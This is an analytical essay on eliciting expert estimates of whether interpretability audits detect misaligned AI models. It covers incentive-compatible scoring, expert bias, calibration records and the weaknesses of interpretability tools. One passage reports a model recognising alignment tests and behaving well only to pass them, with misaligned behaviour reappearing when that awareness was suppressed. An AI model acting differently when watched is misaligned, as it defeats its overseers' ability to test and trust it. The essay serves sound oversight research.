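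Even a tiny stake distorts the report, because a small exaggeration adds very little to the expected squared error. Moving the report 0.01 away from the expert's actual estimate adds only 0.0001. An organizer who knew *b* could correct the report by subtracting *b*/2, but organizers don't know each expert's *b*.

For some panelists, the stake would be much larger than the payment for accuracy. A shareholder with $40 million in stock would gain $4,000 if moving their answer from 0 to 1 raised the share price by 0.01%. If the organizers pay $1,000 minus $1,000 times the squared error, *b* is 4, and under the formula the shareholder does best by reporting 1 whatever the evidence. To limit the exaggeration to 0.05, the organizers would have to raise the $1,000 to $40,000 for a single question.

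The calculation also assumes that someone will eventually learn whether the audit would have worked. If the chance of finding out is *q*, and the organizers pay for accuracy only when they find out, the report becomes *p* + *b*/(2*q*). If *q* is 1/4, the expert who believes 0.4 and would have reported 0.5 reports 0.8 instead. Organizers could offset this increase by making the accuracy payment four times as large. For hidden goals in future models, though, *q* may be so close to zero that no realistic payment is large enough.

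### When the stake depends on a decision

Many experts care only about what someone does with their estimate. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) uses the example of a small-town mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if the forecast probability of rain is too high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

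A stake like this distorts only the estimates near the threshold. In the audit example, the developer releases the model if the detection probability is at least 0.5. Suppose it relies on one expert, who is paid by the Brier score and to whom the release is worth 0.04 on the same scale. An expert who believes the probability is 0.4 can secure the release by reporting 0.5, which lowers their expected payment by only 0.01. At a belief of 0.3, the loss is 0.04 and the expert breaks even. Experts with beliefs below 0.3 or above 0.5 do best to report honestly, while those with beliefs between 0.3 and 0.5 report 0.5. An expert who wants to stop the release just as badly will report slightly less than 0.5 for any belief between 0.5 and 0.7.

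Boutilier proposes paying the expert a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision, so that the expert's total gain equals the score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting has this form. The organizers can make the deduction after the decision, so the expert doesn't need to know the threshold in advance. Keeping the threshold secret without making the deduction weakens the temptation to misreport but doesn't remove it, because the expert can still guess the threshold.

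The scheme requires the organizers to know what each decision is worth to the expert. Boutilier shows that if they know this value only to within some margin, an expert can gain at most twice that margin by misreporting, or at most the margin itself if the organizers consistently use, say, the midpoint of their range. A release that raised the share price by 1% would be worth $400,000 to the shareholder. If the organizers knew only that the value was between $300,000 and $500,000, the shareholder could still gain as much as $200,000 by misreporting, compared with an accuracy payment of perhaps $1,000. The shareholder would also have to agree to hand over several hundred thousand dollars if the release went ahead, and would surely decline to join the panel. Boutilier suggests consulting experts whose interests are small or agree with the decision-maker's, or who can't refuse to take part.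 For audit panels, whom to invite probably matters more than how to pay them.

### Why payment doesn't cure a sincere bias

All these formulas take the belief *p* as given. If an expert's hopes have already moved *p* from 0.4 to 0.6, the expert will honestly report 0.6 under a perfect payment rule. An expert offered a larger reward may study the evidence for longer, but one who looks mostly for confirmation may just find more of it.

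There is some direct evidence that a stake changes what people privately believe. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments that compared people's public statements with their private judgments. Affiliation with an interested party influenced both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. The researchers infer that participants believed their own biased assessments. An earlier article on financial auditors, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), offers a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

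### Wishful thinking in the laboratory

Before the 1932 presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking may explain this, but people may also support a candidate because they expect him to win, or the same newspapers may shape both the preference and the forecast. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) therefore reviewed only experiments in which the researchers had manipulated what people wanted. The 17 reports it found gave much weaker evidence of wishful thinking than the popularity of the idea would suggest.

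The strongest effect came from a card game. The experimenter tells a participant how many cards in a deck have a mark, and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose money. The participant then predicts whether the next card will have a mark. In one study, students predicted a marked card 61% of the time when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points. Over 12 samples, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it. Rewarding accuracy made little difference (the ratio was 2.09 with rewards and 2.31 without), though there were too few studies to rule out a benefit.

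When researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence instead of a yes-or-no prediction, the effect in games of chance vanished, averaging 0.01 standard deviations over nine samples. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, ran five experiments to find out why. Their results support the idea that people judge the odds realistically but guess in the direction they prefer when a prediction feels arbitrary, such as whether a drawn card will be marked when five of the ten are. This is a good reason to ask panelists for a probability and never for a plain yes or no.

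Estimating a detection probability is most like the task in another group of experiments, where people gave probabilities for contests and other events that didn't depend on pure chance. Krizan and Windschitl found a small average effect of 0.20 standard deviations over five samples, but results varied between studies. In two dart-throwing experiments, people rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the opposing team did. In a trivia contest, participants were too optimistic about their teammate on easy topics and too pessimistic on hard ones. Three of the seven experiments found no significant overall effect.

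In one of the studies that found an effect, participants judged which of two people would win a ten-round estimation contest, and stood to gain $15 if a particular one won. Their preference affected their estimates only if they had already seen the result of the first round. This may apply to audits, because the preference apparently needed a little evidence to have an effect, and interpretability researchers have roughly that much.

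If panelists' honest estimates had a standard deviation of 0.2, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations would move a detection probability by 0.04 and the undetected risk in the example by 0.4 percentage points, which would rarely matter. But the laboratory average could well be too low for audit panelists. Most of these participants had a few dollars or a lottery ticket at stake for an hour, while a specialist may have a career at stake for decades. Krizan and Windschitl also suggest that people restrain their wishful thinking when they know that someone will check the answer, and a panelist on an audit question may never learn the answer, whereas contestants find out who won within minutes.

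### Forensic experts on opposite sides

For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two tools for assessing sex offenders, in return for some paid consulting. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states signed up, and 108 came back three weeks later to score case files. A lawyer met each of them for about 15 minutes and told half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defense. There was no legal case, and everyone scored the same offenders.

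Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, where scores of 30 or more usually count as dangerous, the average gap was about three points. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary error should produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. Experience, specialty and attitudes to sex offenders didn't explain the difference between the two sides. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that some experts showed no sign of bias.

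In real trials, opposing experts disagree far more than they should. Palo Alto University describes a field study in which their agreement on the same offenders was only 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But lawyers choose their experts and may hire people who already lean their way, a possibility that *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* examines. The false story let Murrie and colleagues choose each expert's side, so selection can't explain the difference they found. Interpretability researchers who joined a company because they already believed in its methods may be biased both by that belief and by working there.

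When the researchers sent participants their results, nearly everyone thought other people were more vulnerable to bias. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes surveys in which forensic evaluators likewise saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves, and named willpower and introspection as possible cures. So asking panelists whether their stake has affected their estimate is unlikely to reveal much.

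The gap was larger on the psychopathy checklist than on the Static-99, which relies less on the scorer's judgment. Estimating a detection probability relies almost entirely on judgment, so panels may in that respect be more vulnerable than courts. If the standard deviation is again assumed to be 0.2, a gap of 0.85 standard deviations is 0.17 in the detection probability, or 1.7 percentage points of undetected risk. This is a rough upper figure, since 0.85 was the largest effect in the experiment. The gap is also between two opposed groups, and without a neutral group we can't tell how far either side was from an unbiased score.

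Later results are mixed. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess the credibility of a child's statement about sexual abuse. Each participant was told they had been hired by the defense, the court or the accessory prosecution, which represents the alleged victim. The credibility ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the defense group emphasized evidence against the statement more than the prosecution group did. The study had fewer participants than planned, so it could have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

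If audit panelists behave like this, an expert with a conflict of interest could submit a reasonable estimate and still bias the panel through the evidence they bring to the discussion. Half of Otzipka and Volbert's participants also used a structured method, comparing every piece of evidence with every hypothesis in a grid. The method had no significant effect on their ratings or choice of evidence. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier experiments by other researchers in which asking people to consider the opposite side, or giving them alternative scenarios, didn't remove the bias. These results support Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's pessimism, at least about remedies that an expert applies alone.

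### Psychotherapists who test their own treatments

Psychotherapy researchers often run trials of a treatment that they invented or teach. Their attachment to it, called researcher allegiance, resembles an interpretability researcher's attachment to a method, and may involve no money. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found a correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and results, which means that allegiance accounts for about 7% of the variation in results. A much-cited estimate from 1999, which Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) repeat, was 69%. The size of the association also depended on whether the reviewers themselves favored the theory that allegiance causes bias, so allegiance seems to affect research on allegiance too.

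Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues examined 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (2015). They counted a trial as allegiant if, for instance, one of its authors had developed the treatment or trained the therapists. The treatment's odds ratio was 1.31 times as large in these trials as in the others (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). If independent researchers found that a treatment doubled the odds of recovery, allegiant ones would typically find that it multiplied them by 2.6. However, the allegiant trials had the less favorable results in 12 of the 30 meta-analyses.

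The effect was larger, at 2.39, when the same person had developed the treatment and also trained or supervised the therapists, though this is based on only six comparisons. It was close to zero for cognitive behavioral therapy, the most studied treatment. It was also close to zero in trials that checked whether therapists delivered the treatment as intended, but 1.54 in trials that didn't. An outside check on the work may limit the bias, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to be sure.

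Researchers might also prefer a treatment because it really is better. *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (Munder, Flückiger and colleagues, 2012) tested this using 29 comparisons between versions of a trauma therapy that work about equally well. If allegiance only reflected real differences, it should not have predicted the results, but it explained 12% of the variation in them. This is weaker evidence than the forensic experiment because nobody assigned the allegiances at random, but it makes it less plausible that allegiance only reflects real differences. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* advises against treating allegiance as deliberate manipulation and describes it as a human tendency to believe in one's own ideas.

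These studies measured the results of trials, not forecasts, so their numbers can't be used to estimate how far off a panelist's probability will be. They are more relevant to the evidence that panelists read, much of which comes from people testing tools they invented. Some psychotherapy researchers argue that allegiant teams get better results partly because they are better at delivering the treatment they favor. The same could be true of audits. A tool's inventor may find eight out of ten planted flaws with it because of skill that took years to acquire. But the panel is asked about an audit by four other auditors with ten working days, so an inventor's answer of 0.8 could be right for their own audits and far too high for that one.

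## How accurately researchers in young technical fields have judged their own methods

An inventor's answer of 0.8 would be less worrying if researchers usually judged their own methods well. Nobody can yet check whether they do for interpretability audits, but physics, medicine and energy research have records of past estimates and their outcomes. Researchers in all three fields have been too sure of their estimates, though medical researchers were too optimistic about their own work and energy experts were too pessimistic.

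### Overestimation and overprecision

Suppose an expert gives a detection probability of 0.8 for a certain kind of audit. Auditors then try it on 100 misaligned models and catch 50. The expert has overestimated by 0.3. With the 10% prior from the earlier example, this understates the chance that a model is misaligned and the audit misses it by 3 percentage points.

Overprecision means giving ranges that are too narrow. Suppose an expert estimates the detection probability for 20 kinds of audit, giving each a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. About two of the 20 ranges should miss. Instead, ten miss, five because the truth is higher and five because it is lower. The expert's best guesses may still be right on average, in which case there is no overestimation. But a decision-maker who relied on the low ends of the ranges would be too optimistic about five kinds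 of audit, when the expert had led them to expect about one.

An expert can also be too pessimistic and too sure at the same time.

### Error bars in physics

Physicists publish a measurement with an error bar that indicates how far off it might be. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared historical values of constants such as the speed of light with later, better ones and found that the error bars had consistently been too small. One measure they used was the surprise index, the share of true values that fall outside a range meant to contain 98% of them, so it should be 2%. The index was 7% for 306 estimates of particle properties. It ranged from 7% to 57% in seven other sets of measurements, with a median of 14%.

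An error bar covers only the errors that the physicist has thought of. In the 2002 reprint of the paper, Henrion and Fischhoff give the example of Robert Millikan, who measured the electron's charge in 1912 by watching drops of oil. Fifteen years later his result turned out to be wrong by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air, an error that watching more drops would not have fixed. Similarly, a team could test an interpretability tool on a thousand models with planted flaws and get a very precise success rate, but that rate would be too high for real misalignment if the planted flaws were all easier to find.

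Agreement between laboratories can mislead as well. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometers per second below the modern one. Some historians call this a bandwagon effect. Physicists may look harder for mistakes when their result differs from others' and stop looking once it agrees. Interpretability specialists who have read the same papers could agree closely on a detection probability for a similar reason.

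A larger and more recent check, *Not Normal* (Bailey 2016), found much the same. It compared each of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities with other measurements of the same quantity. If the error bars were right and errors followed the usual bell curve, 4.6% of pairs would differ by more than two standard uncertainties. The actual share was 22% for physical constants, 18% for medical research and 16% for particle physics. Differences of more than five standard uncertainties should occur in about one pair in two million, but they occurred in 7.8% of pairs for physical constants.

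The worst figure, 35%, came from studies in which several laboratories measured the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing what result to expect or what the others had found. Bailey argues that these studies should be free of bias from expectations or selective publication. Their error bars were still far too narrow, so people can overstate their precision even without a stake in the answer. An audit panel of entirely neutral members would probably have the same problem.

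Bailey's preferred explanation for measurement errors is an influence that nobody thought of. For the first five years that a particle collider near Geneva ran, no one considered that local trains might affect its measurements. Physicists then found that current leaking from the railway was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbing its magnets.

Physicists can repeat a measurement with different equipment, and they usually find out who was right. Interpretability panelists can do neither for the models that matter most, so their ranges are probably at least as overprecise as physicists'. Because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, a range of 0.1 to 0.9 can miss the true value by at most 0.1, but it is hard to get experts to give a range that makes them look uninformed.

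### Doctors who forecast their own trials

A closer parallel is a researcher who predicts whether their own treatment will pass a test. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the lead scientists of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. Before the results were known, each gave the probability that the treatment would show a statistically significant benefit on the trial's main outcome, that the trial would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would close on time.

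| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Investigators' mean squared error | Error from quoting the historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| On-time closure | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

On the scientific question, the investigators did no better than someone who answered 50% every time, which gives a squared error of 0.25. They did much worse on the two practical questions than someone who quoted the success rate of earlier trials.

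Most of the investigators' forecasts were too high, but they still ranked the trials usefully. When one trial found a significant benefit and another didn't, the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher probability about 76% of the time. Interpretability specialists might likewise be better at ranking audits from most to least promising than at giving the probability for any one of them.

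An error of this size would matter to a release decision. If a panel estimated 0.60 and the true value was 0.43, the undetected risk in the example would be 5.7%, not the 4% implied by the panel's estimate, and a model that should have failed the 5% limit would pass. The investigators' worse record on practical questions also matters, because the sample question in the first section sets the auditors a deadline and so is partly about schedules.

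Only 17% of the investigators replied, and just 104 of their trials had a result on the main outcome. Benjamin and colleagues also didn't have a neutral group forecast the same trials, so we can't tell how much of the investigators' optimism came from their stake in the trials.

### Energy experts who expected too little

Experts on wind power made the opposite mistake and were too pessimistic. In a 2015 survey, published as *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs* (2016), their median forecast was that the cost of wind energy would fall by 24% to 30% by 2030, with a 10% chance of a fall of more than 40%. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) found that onshore costs fell by 28% to 36% and offshore costs by 28% to 49% between 2014 and 2019. The fall expected by 2030 had taken about five years. Costs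 in 2019 were even below the experts' low-cost scenario, and the experts had put the chance of that at only 10%, so their range of forecasts was also too narrow.

Wiser and colleagues had worried about the opposite error, that advocacy would make wind experts too optimistic. They find it hard to explain why the forecasts were wrong. Auctions put more pressure on prices than the experts had foreseen, and turbines grew faster. Low interest rates and cheap materials also helped, but they explain only a small part of the gap. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) adds that virtually all forecasts from around 2015 were wrong, so a different panel would probably have been wrong too.

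Among the wind-energy experts, accuracy had no statistical relationship with the type of organization they worked for. For offshore wind, the experts whom the organizers had classed as leading did better, and for onshore wind, those with knowledge of whole systems or of several regions did. The more accurate experts also gave wider ranges. The finding about employers is only moderately strong evidence against sorting experts by employer, because it covers five years in one industry and the type of employer is a crude measure of an expert's stake. An academic, for example, may consult for a turbine maker.

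Other energy technologies show a similar pattern. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts for six technologies against 2019 costs. Simple models that extended past trends did better than the experts, and their ranges contained the true cost more often. But CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that both the models and the experts overestimated costs for five of the six. It warns against generalizing from so few technologies, whose costs tend to move together. *Clean technology cost projections* finds many recent projections still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, describe experts' forecasts about technology in general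 as often inaccurate and seriously overconfident.

Asking experts for ratings instead of forecasts may help. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customized. Analysts then use the history of other technologies to turn these ratings into a cost forecast. In a check against wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. An audit panel could rate, for example, how closely a new model resembles the ones on which researchers tested the tools, but nobody yet has the historical data needed to turn such a rating into a detection probability.

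The doctors may have expected too much because they were forecasting a single project that they ran themselves, and it is easy to overlook the ways one's own project can fail. The wind experts were forecasting the combined work of a whole industry, and may have expected too little because they overlooked improvements that strangers would make. If this is right, interpretability researchers will tend to overestimate an audit next month that uses their own tools, but may underestimate what audits in 2032 can do.

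### Convincing pictures and interpretability illusions

Interpretability has also had methods that looked better than they were. A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. Many of these maps are persuasive because they outline the object a person would look at, such as a bird or a dog. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues ran a simple check on these methods. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned, and drew the maps again. A map that explains the network should then change completely. Some methods passed, but others, including a popular one called guided backpropagation, produced almost the same picture as before because they were mostly tracing the edges in the image.

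To work out what a neuron does, researchers often collect the sentences that activate it most and look for a common theme. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for a language model called BERT and found that a neuron could have one clear theme in one collection of texts and a different theme in another. They called this an interpretability illusion. A researcher who had used only one collection would have confidently given the neuron the wrong label.

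Experiments that change a model's internals can mislead too. In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that altering one pattern of activity can change a model's answer as a theory predicts, even if the model doesn't normally use that pattern. They called this an illusion, though other researchers dispute the term. Still, an expert who had seen only the successful intervention would have had good reason to believe the theory, and would have been overconfident without being careless.

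Users often lack a way to catch such errors. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining models. About three-quarters said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly. Yet 44% said not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem, and 24% had either not checked whether the explanations matched the model or assumed that they did. More had chosen a method because it was popular (47%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). The sample is small, and people who liked the methods may have been more willing to answer. Most respondents had used older methods, such as those showing which inputs influenced an answer, so the survey is only indirect evidence about audits.

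### Sparse autoencoders on trial

The sparse autoencoder has raised the most hope of any method in recent years. A layer of a language model holds a list of thousands of numbers. Few of the model's neurons stand for a single concept, because a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that converts the list into a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then approximates the original list from the longer one. It is trained to make this reconstruction accurate while keeping few entries nonzero. Researchers hope each entry, called a feature, will correspond to one concept that a person can understand.

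Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team admits that it made slower progress than it could have because it measured how well the autoencoders rebuilt the original numbers, not whether they were useful. The researchers also expected that a detector built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. This matters for audits because a real misaligned model is unfamiliar data for any detector developed on artificial examples. After these and other disappointing results, the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025.

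The newest tests are harsher. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) first built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. A researcher who saw only the 71% figure would have thought the method was working quite well.

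Korznikov and colleagues then applied the idea of the 2018 sanity check to real language models. They built autoencoders in which part of what training normally learns was fixed at random, and compared them with fully trained ones. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for how easily their features can be interpreted, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting known properties of a text from a few features. For changing the model's behavior by editing features, the partly random ones scored slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.72. The researchers conclude that the usual measures can't show that an autoencoder has learned anything meaningful, without claiming that it has learned nothing.

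Sparse autoencoders may also find different features each time they are trained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder can function well without having reproducible features, and Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's known failures. If a feature that seems to represent "intends to deceive" disappears when the autoencoder is retrained, an audit that relies on it would have trouble meeting a requirement that a second team reproduce the evidence.

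These results should lower an estimate for an audit that relies on sparse autoencoders, but by less than it first appears, because most of the comparisons involve a concept the researchers already had in mind. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at detecting or changing a known concept, but that the autoencoders are "pretty great" at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. Auditors looking for a hidden goal need such suggestions because they don't know what the goal is. Google DeepMind mentions that sparse autoencoders have helped extract a planted hidden goal from a model.

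### A success with a real model

The skeptics also have to explain a 2025 result from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on the model before release, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers calculated the difference between the model's internal activity on a prompt that suggested a test and on one that suggested a real conversation. When they subtracted this difference from the model's internal activity during the tests, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%.

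Interpretability researchers corrected an audit of a commercial product that behavioral tests alone would have got wrong. Google DeepMind's team points out that a technique based on one pair of prompts was enough, and that sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of investment. An expert asked in 2024 which tools would be useful in a real audit could easily have predicted that interpretability would help but chosen the wrong method.

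The case doesn't yield a detection probability. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate may be higher than 8%. The intervention can also have side effects, and Google DeepMind considers it a core difficulty to show that reduced awareness, rather than a side effect, changed the behavior. The success may not even count under the sample question, which lets auditors *read* a model's internal activity, because Anthropic's researchers altered that activity and then watched what the model did.

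### Goals, forecasts and how they stand

Public statements about interpretability often mix goals with forecasts. In his 2025 essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has a goal of reaching the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also makes a forecast, saying he would "bet strongly" that, on the current trajectory, within 5 to 10 years interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI (an "MRI for AI").

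Managers set ambitious goals partly to motivate people, so a company that misses one has not necessarily misjudged anything. It would be unfair to score Amodei as if he had given a high probability of meeting the 2027 goal. A panelist also shouldn't use that goal as evidence that audits will soon be reliable.

Shortly after the essay appeared, Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that neither interpretability nor behavioral testing is on course to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He had previously believed that interpretability was a realistic path to such safeguards, and perhaps the only one. His reasons include the way networks mix concepts together and the errors built into the best current tools. He also thinks it is very hard to prove that something is absent, because auditors who find no sign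 of deception may have missed it.

| Statement | Kind | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: interpretability reliably detects most model problems | Goal | 2027 | Apparently not met yet |
| Amodei: a reliable "MRI for AI" | Forecast, with no exact probability | 2030 to 2035 | Open |
| Nanda: high reliability against superintelligence is out of reach without a breakthrough | Forecast, held with limited confidence | None | Open |
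| Google DeepMind: detectors built on readable features cope better with unfamiliar data | Prediction about its own method | Tested by 2025 | Mostly false |

"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, and "most model problems" could mean most kinds of problem or most individual cases. On the evidence published so far, Anthropic is still short of the goal under any reading. Barez and colleagues, in their November 2026 survey of the field, still find it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioral tests handle badly.

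Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they may seem to. Nanda takes high reliability to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. An expert could agree with him and still give a detection probability of 0.8 for an audit of a current model, or expect, as Nanda does, that interpretability will improve a set of imperfect safeguards. Amodei's "high probability" of finding a wide range of problems could also be well below 99.9%. Panelists who cite either of them to support a number should have to explain which models and what level of reliability they mean.

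Nanda's team changed direction with him, announcing in late 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now picks practical tasks that stand in for a safety goal, such as stopping a current model from noticing that it is being tested, and tries the simplest methods first. The team says it was disappointed by the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own, but can't rule out that such work would succeed with more time.

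The pivot is useful evidence for an audit panel because these researchers had a strong reason to defend an approach they had spent years on. They still aren't neutral, because they now have a new approach to defend, and it looks better if the old one has failed.

### Do the people who build the tools doubt them most?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie theorized that insiders can be less certain of their results than the people who use them, contrary to the usual worry about insiders. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, he called this pattern a "certainty trough". The people who produced the accuracy figures were quite uncertain about them because they knew how much judgment was involved. Critics outside the missile program were uncertain too. Uncertainty was lowest in between, among people who were committed to the missiles and used the figures but hadn't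 produced them. One source of doubt was that nobody could test a missile along the route it would take in a war, much as nobody can yet test an audit on the models of most concern.

On an interpretability panel, the theory predicts that the researchers who build the tools will give lower or wider estimates than the executives and policy advocates who rely on their work. Some evidence supports this. Nanda and his team are among the field's most pointed critics, and specialists wrote a long list of its open problems. Amodei, who leads a company that plans to use the tools, is more hopeful, and the Federation of American Scientists' memo restated his hopes as something closer to fact. Many users whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed were satisfied with explanations they had no good way to check.

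But these are only a handful of cases, and it would be easy to pick others that don't fit. The doctors in the clinical trials study were producing the knowledge themselves, and they overestimated their chances. Inventors of psychotherapies tend to report better results for their own treatments. Google DeepMind's researchers were also hopeful about sparse autoencoders at first, and became doubtful only after the method failed on practical tasks. Perhaps doubt comes from testing a tool hard, and building one just gives researchers more opportunities to test it. If so, an organizer could learn more by asking experts what they have tried and failed to do with a tool than by asking whether they helped invent it.

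MacKenzie was also describing how certain people were, and uncertain people are not automatically accurate.

### When AI itself moves faster than expected

Forecasts of AI capabilities give little support for assuming that everyone in AI is too optimistic and lowering every estimate by a standard amount. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do a year later on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the problems, and it solved 50.3%. But they somewhat overestimated progress in making image classifiers resistant to deliberate manipulation, which is closer to a safety problem.

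Faster progress in AI could raise or lower detection probabilities. Nanda limits his pessimism to research done by humans, because he doesn't feel able to predict what large numbers of AI systems working on interpretability might achieve. If they improve interpretability as much as engineers improved wind turbines, today's estimates for audits in 2032 will look far too low. But more capable models may be harder to audit. Tests that had worked on earlier models failed on Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it was better at recognizing them, and a later model might learn to recognize the researchers' interventions too.

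## Choosing between knowledgeable and neutral experts

Most of the people who have tested interpretability tools hardest have a stake in those tools, which could bias their estimates in the same direction. Generalists usually have less at stake, but they also know less, so their estimates will probably be more scattered. Which group is better depends on how large the bias and the scatter are, and on the size of the panel, because averaging many answers reduces scatter but not a shared bias.

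### Bias, spread and panel size

Suppose a group of experts answers many questions like the sample one about model M, and someone later learns the true detection probabilities. The group's bias is the average amount by which its members overestimate. Its spread is the standard deviation of their errors around that average, and the variance is the spread squared. Then

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

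In this invented example, insiders, who build or study the tools, overestimate by 0.10 on average and have a spread of 0.10. Outsiders have no bias but a spread of 0.20. One insider's mean squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so a typical error is the square root of that, 0.14. One outsider's mean squared error is 0.04, so a typical error is 0.20. An organizer who can consult only one person should therefore choose an insider. With the 10% prior used earlier, this choice reduces the typical error in the undetected risk from 2 percentage points to 1.4.

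If *n* people's errors are independent apart from the shared bias, averaging their answers divides the variance by *n* but does not reduce the bias. The mean squared error is 0.01 + 0.01/*n* for insiders and 0.04/*n* for outsiders. The two errors are equal with three people in each group, and with ten in each group the outsiders' error is clearly lower. The table gives the typical errors.

| Panel size | Insiders | Outsiders, independent errors | Outsiders, errors correlated at 0.2 |
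|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The last column is probably more realistic than the one before it, since outsiders learn about interpretability from the same few essays and papers. If any two outsiders' errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is 0.04 × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). For ten outsiders, a correlation of 0.1 raises the typical error from 0.06 to 0.09, which cancels more than half of their advantage, and a correlation of 0.2 cancels all of it. At 0.25 or above, insiders win at every panel size. (Insiders' errors may be correlated too, beyond the shared bias, which the table ignores.)

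Neutral people can all make the same mistake. The professional forecasters who badly underestimated AI's progress on the MATH problems had no obvious stake in the answer, and asking more forecasters would probably not have helped much.

Two panels with the same typical error can also make quite different mistakes. Ten insiders and ten outsiders with correlated errors have almost the same typical error, 0.105 and 0.106. If the errors follow a bell curve, the insiders' average will be more than 0.05 too high about 94% of the time, and the outsiders' about 32% of the time. But the outsiders' average will be more than 0.20 too high about 3% of the time, and the insiders' almost never will be. A developer that relies on such panels for every release might prefer the outsiders, because their errors at least vary in direction from one question to the next.

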